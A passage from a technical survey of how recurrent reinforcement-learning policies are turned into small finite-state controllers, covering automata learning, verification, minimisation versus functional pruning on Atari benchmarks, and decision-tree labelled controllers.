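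The learner needs counterexamples when two sequences look alike at first and differ later. Suppose the strategy were to go right on the first two b's and up on the third. The next action on b would be "right" after both i and i b, so the learner would give both sequences the same node and predict "right" for every later b. The equivalence query would return i b b b as a counterexample. The learner would then add longer columns, including one for b b, and split the node because the two rows differ in that column.

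### When the learned controller departs from the strategy

Bork and colleagues applied this to strategies from Storm, a program that explores the beliefs an agent can reach and finds a good action for each. Storm has to stop exploring somewhere, and beyond that point it falls back on simple precomputed strategies. The learner receives a "don't know" symbol for those sequences. It can handle them in three ways:

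- It can keep Storm's fallback strategies, which reproduces the original strategy exactly.
- It can choose at random, in proportion to how often the controller takes each action on the same observation elsewhere. If three transitions on b go right and one goes up, the robot goes right with probability 3/4.
- It can treat "don't know" as "don't care" and merge as many nodes as possible.

The second and third options may produce a different policy from the one Storm computed. The table compares all three with PAYNT, a tool that searches directly for small controllers. Each entry gives the value achieved and the number of nodes.

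| Benchmark | Aim | Exact copy | Random choice | Maximal merging | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| problem-storm-extended | low cost | 3,009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) | 98 (1) |
| refuel-20 | high probability | 0.14 (4) | 0.23 (4) | 0.23 (3) | timed out |
| hallway2 | high reward | 0.05 (16) | 0.16 (17) | 0.06 (12) | timed out |
| grid-avoid-4-01 | high probability | 0.75 (5) | 0.90 (6) | 0.67 (3) | 0.93 (5) |
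| rocks-12 | low cost | 38 (2) | 38 (2) | infinite (1) | timed out |
| 4x5x2-95 | high reward | 1.29 (18) | 1.28 (18) | 1.26 (16) | 2.02 (4) |

Departing from Storm's strategy often helps, because that strategy is weakest where the exploration stopped. In the first benchmark, merging replaces 61 nodes with one and reduces the cost from 3,009 to 98. In rocks-12, the same rule removes one node and makes the expected cost infinite, presumably because the agent is no longer certain to finish. Since learning usually takes less than a second, Bork and colleagues suggest trying every option and keeping the best controller.

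More than 80 per cent of their controllers have fewer than ten nodes, and more than half have fewer than four. Their most striking reduction is on the hallway2 benchmark, where maximal merging takes 4,517 belief states down to 12 nodes. The exact copy of that strategy is nearly as small, at 16 nodes, and it describes what Storm actually computed. Exactness matters less if engineers run the learned controller instead of the original, because they are then reading the controller in use.

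Bork and colleagues say that such concise controllers "can generally be considered explainable", especially compared with the original strategies. They point to the controllers' small size and simple structure, in which the next node is never random and actions are random only in a few places. But in one of their examples, the larger machine is at least as easy to describe as the smaller one, which suggests that node count is a rough guide at best. In a 4 × 4 grid, Storm's strategy is to go right three times and then down forever, which takes at least five nodes. PAYNT's controller has three nodes, and the robot goes right once and then alternates between right and down.

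### Controllers that engineers can certify

The case for small machines also rests on verification. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combined the bottleneck method with a model checker, a program that computes whether a system meets a formal requirement. In a small example, an agent starts in one of three states that look alike and has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. The model checker lists the combinations of node and state that cause the failure. If the controller's choices there are close to random, Carr and colleagues train the network on more data. If the controller strongly favors one action, as it does here, they allow more nodes. With two nodes, the agent can alternate between up and down, and it meets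 the requirement.

On larger problems, Carr and colleagues found that adding nodes beyond about six to eight brought little improvement. In one navigation task with 2,725 states, verification took about 2 of the 312 seconds needed for the whole process. They stress that the guarantee applies to the extracted controller, not to the network. A model checker can also certify a finite controller that no human could read, so certification supports using finite machines more than it supports the view that they explain themselves.

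Hudák and colleagues have since replaced the bottleneck with a second network, trained to imitate the first, whose memory selects one of a fixed number of nodes. With Koul and colleagues' codes, the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with code length, the next node can't be random, and the straight-through estimate biases the training. In the newer method, the selection is slightly blurred during training to provide gradients, and the blur shrinks over time. To read off the controller, Hudák and colleagues feed in every combination of node and observation and record the probabilities for actions and next nodes.

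Three nodes were often enough. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the original network reached the target in about 61 per cent of simulated runs, and the three-node controller had a verified 58 per cent probability of reaching it. The figure for a leading solver that works directly from the model was 40 per cent. On a smaller rock-collecting problem, that solver did clearly better than both the network and the controller.

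Three nodes were too few for some harder tasks, in which one controller had to work in thousands of variants of an environment. In one of these tasks, the controller fell further behind the original network as that network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, it matched the original, so the limited memory caused the gap. Even a three-node controller can have a huge table. One of their problems has about 158,000 observations, so three nodes need about 474,000 action rows.

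Recent work on algorithmic tasks goes further and proves what the extracted machine does. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the basic method for recurrent networks, which treats the memory vector after each input sequence as a state of an automaton and merges vectors that lead to the same outputs for every further input. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, apply a similar idea to agents that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They chose controllers that can track a state, which standard transformers can do only to a limited extent. The agents learn addition, for example, from recordings of an expert's observations and actions on numbers of up to three digits.

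To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues group memory vectors that lie within a small distance of each other and merge groups until each symbol leads to only one next node. If this produces a contradiction, they halve the distance and start again. They also constructed a 14-state machine (the expert's has 11) that adds correctly on every input of the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones, so testing the result is not enough. They show that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs must be to rule out such cases.

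Papazov and colleagues therefore give proofs that the AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote and the researchers checked. Eight certificates cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a controller that can simulate any binary Turing machine. Each proof matches the extracted nodes to phases of the expert's algorithm and shows that every step preserves the match. Someone still had to work out what the nodes mean, although knowing the algorithm beforehand helped. The proofs apply to the trained network only under a further assumption. For machines extracted by grouping, the assumption is that no future run will leave the extracted graph. Papazov and colleagues support this with sampled runs, in which the graph stopped changing after 23 trajectories.

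## The view that shrinking a machine destroys its meaning

Two of the three researchers who extracted the small Atari machines later argued against minimising them. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) use the same bottleneck method to turn a recurrent network into a machine, but they do not merge its nodes. They had found minimised machines useful for learning broad facts about a policy, such as whether the agent ignores the screen, but had great difficulty working out what an individual node was for. They argue that minimisation preserves what the agent does but can merge situations that, to a person, have nothing in common.

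The evidence for this view comes from the game frames behind each node. In a minimised Ms. Pac-Man machine, a single node branches on four very different frames. One is from early in the game, with plenty left to eat and not all the ghosts out yet. Two are from the middle, one with no ghost nearby and one with a ghost very close. The last is from near the end, with little left to eat. In Boxing, one node covers landing a punch, taking a punch and standing apart. The minimised Pong machines have only three or four nodes, so a reader could memorise one, but the frames that lead into one of those nodes look just as unrelated, and the reader could still be unable to name the nodes.

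### How merging hides one decision and creates others

Merging looks only forward, and a minimisation program is free to fill the gaps in a table built from recorded runs. An invented machine shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent plays a ball game in rounds, and the recordings give eight nodes and the observation symbols a to k:

| Node | Action | Recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | a leads to 2 |
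| 2 | wait | b leads to 3 |
| 3 | up | c leads to 4 |
| 4 | wait | d leads to 4, e leads to 5 |
| 5 | down | f leads to 6, g leads to 7 |
| 6 | up | h leads to 8 |
| 7 | wait | i leads to 8, j leads to 8 |
| 8 | down | k leads to 3 |

No symbol occurs in more than one row, so no two nodes send the same symbol to different places. The program can therefore merge all the nodes that have the same action, which leaves one node each for "wait", "up" and "down". It can also merge the symbols into three groups: a, c, d and g lead to "wait", b, f and k lead to "up", and the rest lead to "down". In the resulting machine, each of the three merged symbols leads to the same node whichever node the agent was in. The machine looks like an agent with no memory that reacts to the current frame, which is how Koul and colleagues read their three-node Pong machine.

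In the original table, by contrast, the agent seems to follow a routine, and node 5 is the only place where its next action depends on what it observes. Node 4 also seems to offer a choice, but suppose that in every recorded round the agent goes round the loop there exactly once. After merging, nodes 5 and 8 are part of the same node, and all three of the new nodes have more than one way out, so the one real decision is hard to find among the apparent ones.

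The published results show the same pattern. One Boxing machine has 1,097 nodes, 1,095 observation symbols and no decision points, which are nodes where the next node depends on the observation. Minimisation reduces it to 14 nodes, all of them decision points. Boxing has 18 possible actions, so the program may have done little more than group nodes by action. Of the 20 minimised machines that Danesh and colleagues report, 18 consist entirely of decision points. One of their Pong machines goes from 383 nodes with no decision points to three nodes that are all decision points. The large machine depicts an agent that never needs to look at the screen, but after minimisation the agent appears to look at every step. Both machines get the maximum score of 21.

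The gaps can also affect performance. In the Atari games, which contain no randomness, the minimised machines score exactly the same as the originals. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft under varying conditions, one machine's average score falls from 205 to 147 after minimisation. This is probably because the varying conditions put the agent in situations missing from the recordings, where it depends on the entries that the program filled in.

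### Keeping only the decision points

Nobody can read a drawing with a thousand nodes, so Danesh and colleagues also need a way to make it smaller. They use four reductions that shorten the drawing without changing the machine. Applied to the invented machine, they work like this:

1. **Cutting the start-up and the ending.** Suppose the game ignores the controls for the first two steps. Nodes 1 and 2 then become a single arrow marked "2". A person has to mark where play really begins and ends, which is usually easy.
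2. **Unrolling loops.** The arrow from node 4 back to itself looks like a decision about when to leave. Counting visits during a run shows that the agent always goes round once, so the drawing can show node 4 twice in a row instead.
3. **Merging parallel arrows.** Symbols i and j both lead from node 7 to node 8, so one arrow can stand for both.
4. **Collapsing sequences.** Wherever there is only one way on, the agent does the same thing whatever it observes. A run of such nodes becomes a dotted arrow labelled with its length.

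After an opening stretch, only node 5 and two arrows remain. Each arrow leaves node 5 and returns to it six steps later, one beginning with "up" and the other with "wait". The reader now knows where to look, and node 5 still has the definite place in the round that it lost in the merged machine.

For Bowling, this procedure leaves 5 decision points out of 630 nodes. An 895-node machine for Ms. Pac-Man has 34 decision points, or 19 after the start-up and ending are removed. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the dotted arrows hide a lot. A reader learns that the agent carries out a fixed series of actions but not what the series is meant to achieve.

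### Why one branch and not the other

After finding a decision point, the reader needs to know what the agent responds to there. The branches are labeled only with code numbers, and two frames that lead to different branches may look almost the same. Danesh and colleagues developed differential attention, which compares two such frames and highlights the pixels that led the agent to different branches.

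It builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in a network's output among its inputs. The method starts from a baseline image b and gradually changes it into the image of interest, x. Along the way it measures how sensitive the output f is to each pixel. The contribution of pixel i is its total change multiplied by its average sensitivity:

```
IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt
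```

The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(b). For example, if the output is the product of two pixel values and the pixels change from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. The first pixel contributes 3 of that increase and the second contributes 2.

The usual baseline is a blank or random image, and the result explains why the network responds to x at all. Danesh and colleagues instead use a frame from the other branch, so the result explains why the controller took one branch rather than the other. For each place where the two frames' bottleneck codes differ, the tool calculates the pixels' contributions to the number just before rounding. It then averages the sizes of these contributions into one map. A pixel that is the same in both frames always gets zero.

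In Pong, the reduced drawing has one decision point, which the agent reaches once per round and leaves by one of three loops. The frames for two of these branches are nearly identical, but Danesh and colleagues found that the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. The agent was choosing its loop by whether the round was odd or even. The map for the two branches correctly highlights the ball and the tips of the paddles, but most people would wrongly conclude from it that the agent is aiming.

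### Testing whether a switch matters

This made Danesh and colleagues suspect that many decisions serve no purpose. They compare such an agent to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one based on whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's behaviour depends on the temperature, but the driver could ignore it and arrive just as soon.

No amount of studying the graph can settle whether a decision is of this kind, so they test it by experiment. They call the procedure functional pruning:

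1. Run the machine several times and count how often the controller takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the controller would have taken it, send it down the most used branch instead.
3. Run the machine again. If the score has dropped by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch.
4. Repeat this for the other branches and decision points.

In the invented machine, the test might remove the branch for g. The agent would then press "up" after node 5 whatever it observed. If the agent still scored as many points, the decision did not matter, and the policy could be a fixed loop of actions.

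The table gives one machine for each task. Danesh and colleagues extracted two per task, with codes of different lengths.

| Task | Nodes | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060, 3,080 |
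| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9, 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point and the score stayed the same or rose slightly, so each policy could be replaced by a fixed sequence of actions. Danesh and colleagues had not expected this, and earlier work with attention maps had suggested that Atari agents rely heavily on what they see. They repeated the study with a second learning algorithm, R2D2, whose agents were much stronger in several games, including one that scored 390,000 in Seaquest. Pruning again removed every decision point in all seven games.

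That repetition is the closest thing to a later test of the finding, and it comes from the same researchers. In separate but related work, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace some of an agent's choices with "repeat the previous action" and measure how many real choices the agent needs to keep 90 per cent of its score. It needs to choose for itself on only 22 per cent of steps in CartPole and 42 per cent in Pong, but on 92 per cent in Seaquest and 93 per cent in Space Invaders.

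These results are compatible with those of Danesh and colleagues, because functional pruning tests whether the agent needs the observation, while Pouget and colleagues test whether it needs the action. In a fixed sequence of actions, nearly every action may be essential even though the agent never has to look at the screen.

They also found that how often an agent visits a state is a poor measure of how much its decision there matters. In CartPole, the pole is usually upright, but the important decisions come when it is about to fall. Functional pruning uses frequency only to choose the order of the tests and the replacement branch, so a rare but vital branch should survive. Testing branches one at a time could still keep useless branches, if two can be removed together without harm but removing either alone does harm. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) argues that judging decisions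 in groups measures their importance more accurately.

### Tasks in which the agent has to look

Some decisions survived pruning in CartPole and Acrobot, two small control problems in which conditions vary from run to run. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The pruned machine has one main node for pushing left and one for pushing right. Differential attention identified the pole's speed as the most important variable, followed by its angle. Danesh and colleagues plotted the agent's decisions against these variables and found a clear threshold. The agent pushes left until the pole's speed becomes positive, and then it pushes right. The decision to switch back depends on both speed and angle.

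Acrobot is a hanging arm with two links and a motor at the joint between them. The agent has to swing the tip up to a certain height, but the motor is too weak to lift it directly. In one node, the agent turns the motor one way until the lower link can't rise any further. It then switches to the other node and turns the motor the other way, adding to the pull of gravity. Alternating between the two builds up the swing. This explanation gives a purpose for each node and a reason for each switch, which is what people want from an explanation of a controller.

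Danesh and colleagues contrast this with the minimised Acrobot machine, in which every node leads to every other, and which they tried several times to describe without success. But the minimised machine has three nodes and the pruned one has four, so they barely differ in size. The comparison is also uneven, because only the unmerged machine was pruned. Before pruning, it had nine decision points among its twelve nodes. The clarity therefore seems to come more from removing useless branches than from leaving the nodes unmerged.

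Pruning can help without the rest of the approach. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune policies that other methods have already turned into decision trees, because the trees are often still too large for people to understand.

In Lunar Lander, pruning achieved little. The two machines still had 184 and 230 decision points, which suggests that the agent depends on its observations. Differential attention gave partial insights. Distance to the ground was usually the most important variable, but at the first decision point the agent relies on its horizontal and vertical speed and fires the engine that steadies the craft. Danesh and colleagues could not describe the machine as a whole, but they say that such findings may help people build confidence in the policy or spot problems.

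### Games without chance

The Atari results depend on the games being deterministic. The original console had no source of randomness, and in the standard research version each game starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way. A fixed sequence of actions can therefore match any agent's score, because one can record the agent's actions and replay them.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. In an earlier comparison, this memorisation beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308.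 The score of DQN, a neural network that learned to play under the same conditions, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

Danesh and colleagues answer that the existence of a fixed sequence does not mean a network will learn one. Their networks did branch on observations, and it was reasonable to expect those branches to be useful. This reply is fair for Pong, where the test showed that one loop works in both odd and even rounds, but weaker for Boxing, where the machine never branched. The Boxing machine is a line of 1,097 nodes with one way out of each, so it only records a game and cannot show what the network would have done if the opponent had moved differently.

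Suppose the mouse in the cheese maze uses the five-node Moore machine and always starts in cell 9. It goes up until it sees green, right until it sees white, and then down to the cheese. Every recorded run is the same, so unrolling the loops turns "go up until you see green" into "go up twice". The drawing then has no decision points, and the policy looks like a memorised list of seven moves. The reductions don't change the machine, but the drawing no longer shows that the mouse's moves depend on what it sees. A mouse that followed the list from cell 11 would end in a trap, while one that used the controller would reach the cheese.

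Functional pruning has a similar limit because it judges branches by their effect on reward. A branch that makes no difference to the score may still be part of what the network computes, and may matter in conditions the test never produced. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can change the agent's behaviour and say its purpose is to test whether observations matter. The pruned machine is therefore evidence about what the task requires rather than a description of the original policy.

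A more direct test would be to turn on sticky actions for a network trained on the deterministic game, without retraining it. If the network had only memorised a sequence, its score should collapse as the Brute's did. Danesh and colleagues do not report such a test. Machado and colleagues reproduce a related result by Hausknecht and Stone, who trained agents of another kind. Agents that had memorised the deterministic games did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. Others, trained with random disturbances, scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the randomness. This makes it plausible that networks trained without randomness often depend on memorised sequences.

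### Whether the decision points belong to the network

Even the number of decision points depends on how the machine is extracted. The Space Invaders machine has 102 with shorter codes and 35 with longer ones. The Pong machine has none with shorter codes and two with longer ones. Each machine plays equally well with either code length, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one count.

Danesh and colleagues look for meaning in individual nodes of the unmerged machine, so this matters more for them than for those who minimise it. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* warned about such readings long before. A recurrent network can be so sensitive to its starting conditions that measuring its memory in discrete steps produces a finite machine that the network does not really contain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* makes a related objection to the whole family of methods, that the agent acts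 as if it were following the machine but does not work that way inside.

The approach did worst on Atari games with randomness added. The sequences of nodes from different runs overlapped a little, but most nodes appeared in only some of the runs, and the resulting machines were too tangled to analyse. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their extraction and reductions may not be good enough, or that the networks may store many fixed sequences and respond to a new situation by following the one that fits best. If the second explanation is right, getting a readable machine would require training the network differently.

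Agents can play well even when the game is not deterministic. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that still outperforms the human baseline when its training and evaluation both include sticky actions. Such an agent cannot rely on one memorised sequence, so its decision points would be more worth explaining than those of the seven policies that pruning reduced to fixed sequences.

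## The view that tables should be rewritten as decision trees

Azeem and colleagues replace each action table and each transition table with a decision tree, which sorts observations using yes/no tests. They leave the graph unchanged, whereas the dispute over minimisation is about which of its nodes to merge and which to draw. The agent behaves exactly as before, but a reader can now see which variables its actions depend on in each node and which ones make the controller switch nodes.

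### Trees for policies without memory

A decision tree consists of tests and leaves. A test is a yes/no question about the input, such as "is the way right open?" or "is the temperature at most 19?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the result. Every path from the top to a leaf is therefore a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", and a programmer can copy the tree into code as nested if-else statements.

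Researchers had been writing memoryless policies as trees for years. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) presented a tool for this and compared several tree-learning methods on ten case studies. The tree has to reproduce every row of the policy table, because the table is the whole policy. In most of machine learning, by contrast, a tree is fitted to a sample and should ignore the sample's quirks so that it does well on new cases.

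Azeem and colleagues use a later version of the tool, which Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) describe in *dtControl 2.0*. One example in that paper shows how much the size of a tree depends on the tests it may use. A car has to stay close to the car in front without hitting it, and the table of safe actions has 300,000 rows. If each test compares one variable with a constant, the tree has 987 tests and leaves. The tool can shrink it to three by picking a single action wherever several are safe, but then the car slows to its minimum speed and never gets close. With tests derived from the equations of motion, a tree with 11 tests and leaves keeps all the safe actions. This last tree was so clear that it helped Ashok and colleagues find a bug in their model.

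### Translating a controller

A tree-labelled controller has the same nodes as the original, but each node has an action tree and a transition tree in place of its two tables. The translation handles every table separately, so a nine-node controller becomes 18 trees. For each table, the procedure is:

1. If all rows have the same result, make a leaf with that result and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the test that sorts the rows best and divide the rows by their answers.
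3. Repeat from step 1 with each of the two groups.

To judge how well a test sorts the rows, Azeem and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how mixed the results in a group are:

```
entropy = − Σ p_y · log₂ p_y
```

Here p_y is the share of rows with result y. The entropy is 0 if all rows agree and 1 if two results are equally common. The best test minimizes the sum of the two groups' entropies.

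In the cheese maze, for example, the current observation has no effect on the transitions from n0, so the transition table only has to list the six possible next observations. Two of them make the controller leave n0.

| Next observation | Right open | Down open | Left open | Up open | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yes | no | yes | no | n0 |
| cyan | no | yes | yes | no | n0 |
| blue | no | yes | no | yes | n0 |
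| blank | no | no | no | no | n0 |
| green | yes | yes | no | no | n1 |
| white | yes | yes | yes | no | n1 |

The four wall variables sort these rows as follows:

| Test | Rows answering yes | Rows answering no | Sum of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanGoRight | 1 stays, 2 switch (0.92) | 3 stay (0) | 0.92 |
| CanGoUp | 1 stays (0) | 3 stay, 2 switch (0.97) | 0.97 |
| CanGoDown | 2 stay, 2 switch (1.00) | 2 stay (0) | 1.00 |
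| CanGoLeft | 2 stay, 1 switches (0.92) | 2 stay, 1 switches (0.92) | 1.84 |

CanGoRight has the lowest sum, so it goes at the top. If the way right is closed, the controller always stays in n0, and that branch ends in a leaf. The other branch still contains yellow, green and white, and CanGoDown separates yellow from the other two. The finished tree has two tests:

```
Is the way right open?
  no:  stay in n0
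  yes: Is the way down open?
         no:  stay in n0
         yes: switch to n1
```

So the controller switches from n0 to n1 when the ways right and down are both open. The tree shows that green and white share this condition. In the diagram, they were two colours on the same arrow that seemed to have nothing in common.

The tree that Azeem and colleagues print for this table has a third test because their table contains a mistake about blue, which an exact translation copies. The mistake is at least fairly easy to spot in the tree, where one path leads to n1 whenever the way down is open and the way left is closed, which is true of every blue cell.

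### Reading the trees with care

The controller can do without CanGoUp, which doesn't appear in any tree for the maze. Azeem and colleagues conclude from this absence that CanGoUp plays no role in the decisions, but that is too strong. Blue is the only colour with the way up open, so another tree could use CanGoUp to test for blue.

Whether it appears depends on how the learning method combines the entropies of the two groups. Azeem and colleagues describe a plain sum, but the measure that Ashok and colleagues define for the tool weights each group by its share of the rows. Lower scores are better. In the transition table above, CanGoRight scores best on both measures. In the action table of n0, CanGoUp scores better than CanGoLeft on the plain sum (0.92 against 1.00), but CanGoLeft scores better on the weighted version (0.50 against 0.69). The published tree starts with CanGoLeft. A tree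 that started with CanGoUp would be just as exact and have the same number of tests.

A reader also has to remember that the tree matches the policy only on the rows of the table. It gives an answer for every other observation too. The action tree of n0 works like this:

```
Is the way left open?
  yes: go left
  no:  Is the way down open?
         yes: go up
         no:  INIT
```

According to this tree, a mouse at the green corner would go up, into a wall. The original table has no row for green in n0, so a reader could see that this case never occurs, but the tree doesn't show this.

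A tree's tests also need meaningful variables. Azeem and colleagues note that their method would benefit if models described observations as readings from several sensors instead of identification numbers. Trees would help little with the Atari machines of Koul and colleagues, because the machines' observation symbols are codes that an autoencoder generated.

### Formulas and decision diagrams

A logical formula could also label the arrows. For the arrow from n0 to n1, it would be "CanGoRight and CanGoDown", which is shorter than the tree. Azeem and colleagues prefer trees because a formula doesn't show which parts matter most, whereas a tree has its most important tests near the top. A reader can understand the main cases first and leave the corner cases for later, or ignore them.

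Trees also help when a node has several arrows. Every observation ends up in exactly one leaf, so the conditions for the different arrows can't overlap or leave gaps. If each arrow had its own formula, the reader would have to check for overlaps and gaps.

The test at the top of the tree is "important" only in the sense that it sorts the rows of the table best. Each row counts once, whether the agent makes its observation at every step or never, so the test for a rare observation may well be at the bottom, even if that observation decides whether the agent survives.

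Binary decision diagrams are a more serious alternative to decision trees. Like trees, they sort inputs by yes/no tests, but they merge identical parts, so several paths can lead to the same test. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams are sometimes more compact than trees. They mainly object that the diagrams can test only single bits, so software first has to convert every number into bits. A question such as "is the temperature at most 19?" then takes at least five tests. The tests must also come in the same order on every path, and the diagrams make poor use of inputs that never occur.

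Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), who include three of the four researchers behind the tree-labelled controller, try to meet all of these objections in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. They first learn a decision tree, then build a diagram from the tree's own tests, so "at most 19" is a single test again. Next, they look for an order of the tests that keeps the diagram small. A fixed order can create paths that contradict themselves, such as "at most 19" followed by "more than 20", so they remove those paths. Finally, they merge further parts that differ only on inputs outside the table.

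They tried this on 25 policies and report that it closes 88 per cent of the gap in size between bitwise diagrams and trees. The new diagrams are 16 per cent smaller than the trees on average, but most of that saving comes from one policy, for which the tree has 8,648 tests and the diagram 344. Without that policy, the average saving is about 4 per cent. Eight of the diagrams are smaller than their trees, eight are the same size and nine are larger.

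Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging also helps the reader, just as avoiding duplicate code helps programmers. However, in a tree, the reader can see from the tests above a leaf exactly what must be true there, whereas if several paths lead into a merged part, the reader no longer knows which conditions hold. For small policies the two forms differ little, because merging mostly helps with large ones. Merging might suit transition tables better than action tables, since thousands of a transition table's rows may lead to the same few nodes. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test any transition tables, as all 25 policies were memoryless.

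### Skipping down through the nodes

Azeem and colleagues also change the transitions themselves in one family of controllers. These controllers come from a method by Junges, Jansen and Seshia that works backwards from a target to find a way of reaching it with probability 1. The first round finds a sub-policy that is sure to reach the target from some observations, which then count as winning. Each later round looks for a sub-policy that is sure to reach either the target or an observation that is already winning. Every round adds a node, and the agent starts in the node added last.

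In the maze, n1's sub-policy would come first, since it leads to the cheese from both green and white. n0's sub-policy would come next, since it only has to bring the mouse to one of those two colours.

Suppose this method takes ten rounds and produces nodes n0 to n9, with n0 closest to the target. When the agent makes a winning observation, the controller jumps straight to the node from the round in which the method first found that observation to be winning. From n9 it can jump to any of nine nodes, from n8 to any of eight, and so on. In total, the transition trees have to distinguish up to 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 destinations.

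Azeem and colleagues replace each jump with a series of single steps. Say the controller is in n9 and the agent makes an observation that n2 can handle. The controller moves to n8, where the action for this observation is "skip", so the agent does nothing yet and the controller moves down another node. The same happens in each node down to n3. Node n2 has a real action, which the agent carries out. Each of the nine upper nodes now has only two possible successors, itself and the node below, which makes 18 in total.

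Comparing 45 with 18 understates the gain, because only the 18 includes the option of staying in the same node. The numbers are 54 and 18 when both include it. Azeem and colleagues prove that the policy stays the same.

Skips make the trees smaller, but each tree contains less of the information the reader needs. The original arrow from n9 led directly to n2. With skips, the transition tree of n9 shows only that the controller goes down to n8, and the reader has to look up the observation in the action trees of n8, n7, n6, n5, n4 and n3 to find out where it stops.

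### How much smaller the trees are

Azeem and colleagues compare the number of rows in the tables with the number of tests and leaves in the trees. They use two sets of benchmarks, one of 11 controllers built backwards from the target and one of 29 controllers learned with Bork and colleagues' method. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few huge values than ordinary averages.

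| | Action trees | Transition trees |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.7 times smaller | 13.5 times smaller |
| First set, with skips | 1.87 times smaller | 16.37 times smaller |
| Second set | 1.66 times smaller | 5.54 times smaller |

The translation is quick. For the whole first set it took less than six minutes, compared with 94 minutes for computing the policies.

The averages hide large differences between controllers. These seven are from the first set:

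| Controller | Nodes | Action rows | Action trees | Transition rows | Transition trees | Transition trees with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid (N=6, R=3) | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 | 945 |
| evade (N=6, R=2) | 31 | 908 | 613 | 296,100 | 14,003 | 8,607 |
| intercept (N=7, R=1) | 5 | 575 | 289 | 176,714 | 19,551 | 11,549 |
| intercept (N=7, R=2) | 5 | 554 | 255 | 189,017 | 11,421 | 14,157 |
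| obstacle (N=6) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| refuel (N=6, E=8) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 | 45 |
| rocks (N=4) | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 | 1,968 |

Skips made the transition trees smaller for six of the 11 controllers and had no effect on four. For the remaining one, intercept (N=7, R=2), the trees grew by almost a quarter. Skips can also enlarge the action trees, which must include the new "skip" entries. For avoid (N=7, R=4), the action trees grew from 233 tests and leaves to 359.

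A row and a test are different units, so the ratios need some care. A tree with m leaves has m − 1 tests, so it has 2m − 1 items in total. Ashok and colleagues point out that if every row had a different result, the tree would have almost twice as many items as the table has rows. In the maze controller, for example, the action table of n1 has four rows, but its tree needs three tests and four leaves. The controller's tables have 18 rows in total, and its trees have 18 tests and leaves combined, so by this measure the translation does not make the controller smaller.

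However, a row contains much more than a test does. In the maze, a row has seven values and a result, while a test checks one variable. It is probably fairest to compare rows with leaves, since each leaf ends one rule. By that measure, the action trees for rocks (N=4) are smaller than its tables, because only 396 of their 740 items are leaves, while the tables have 627 rows. The same is true of four controllers in the second set (refuel-06, refuel-08, refuel-20 and hallway), whose action trees also have slightly more items than their tables have rows.

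It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from removing repeated rows, since the tables in the first set can repeat a switch for every current observation. A tree that tests only the next observation avoids this repetition, but so would a shorter table. If the next observation alone always decided the switch in avoid (N=6, R=3), a table with 29,700 rows would be enough. The transition trees would then be about 21 times smaller than the table, rather than 88 times.

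The second set has much less padding because its transitions depend only on the current observation. But its average of 5.54 depends heavily on three controllers that have only one node. They never switch nodes, so their transition tables contain no information. One of these tables has 4,912 rows that all lead to the same node, so replacing it with a single leaf counts as a 4,912-fold reduction. Without these three controllers, the average falls to about 3.8.

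Two more controllers, rocks-16 and rocks-12, have very high ratios for a better reason. Each has two nodes, and in rocks-16 the transition trees replace 2,774 rows with four items. A tree has an odd number of items, so one of the two trees is a single leaf and the other has one test and two leaves. The controller's only switch between nodes therefore depends on a single test, which would be hard to see from the table. This is the method at its best, but it is not typical. Without these two controllers as well, the average ratio is about 2.5, and the median for the full set is 2.9.

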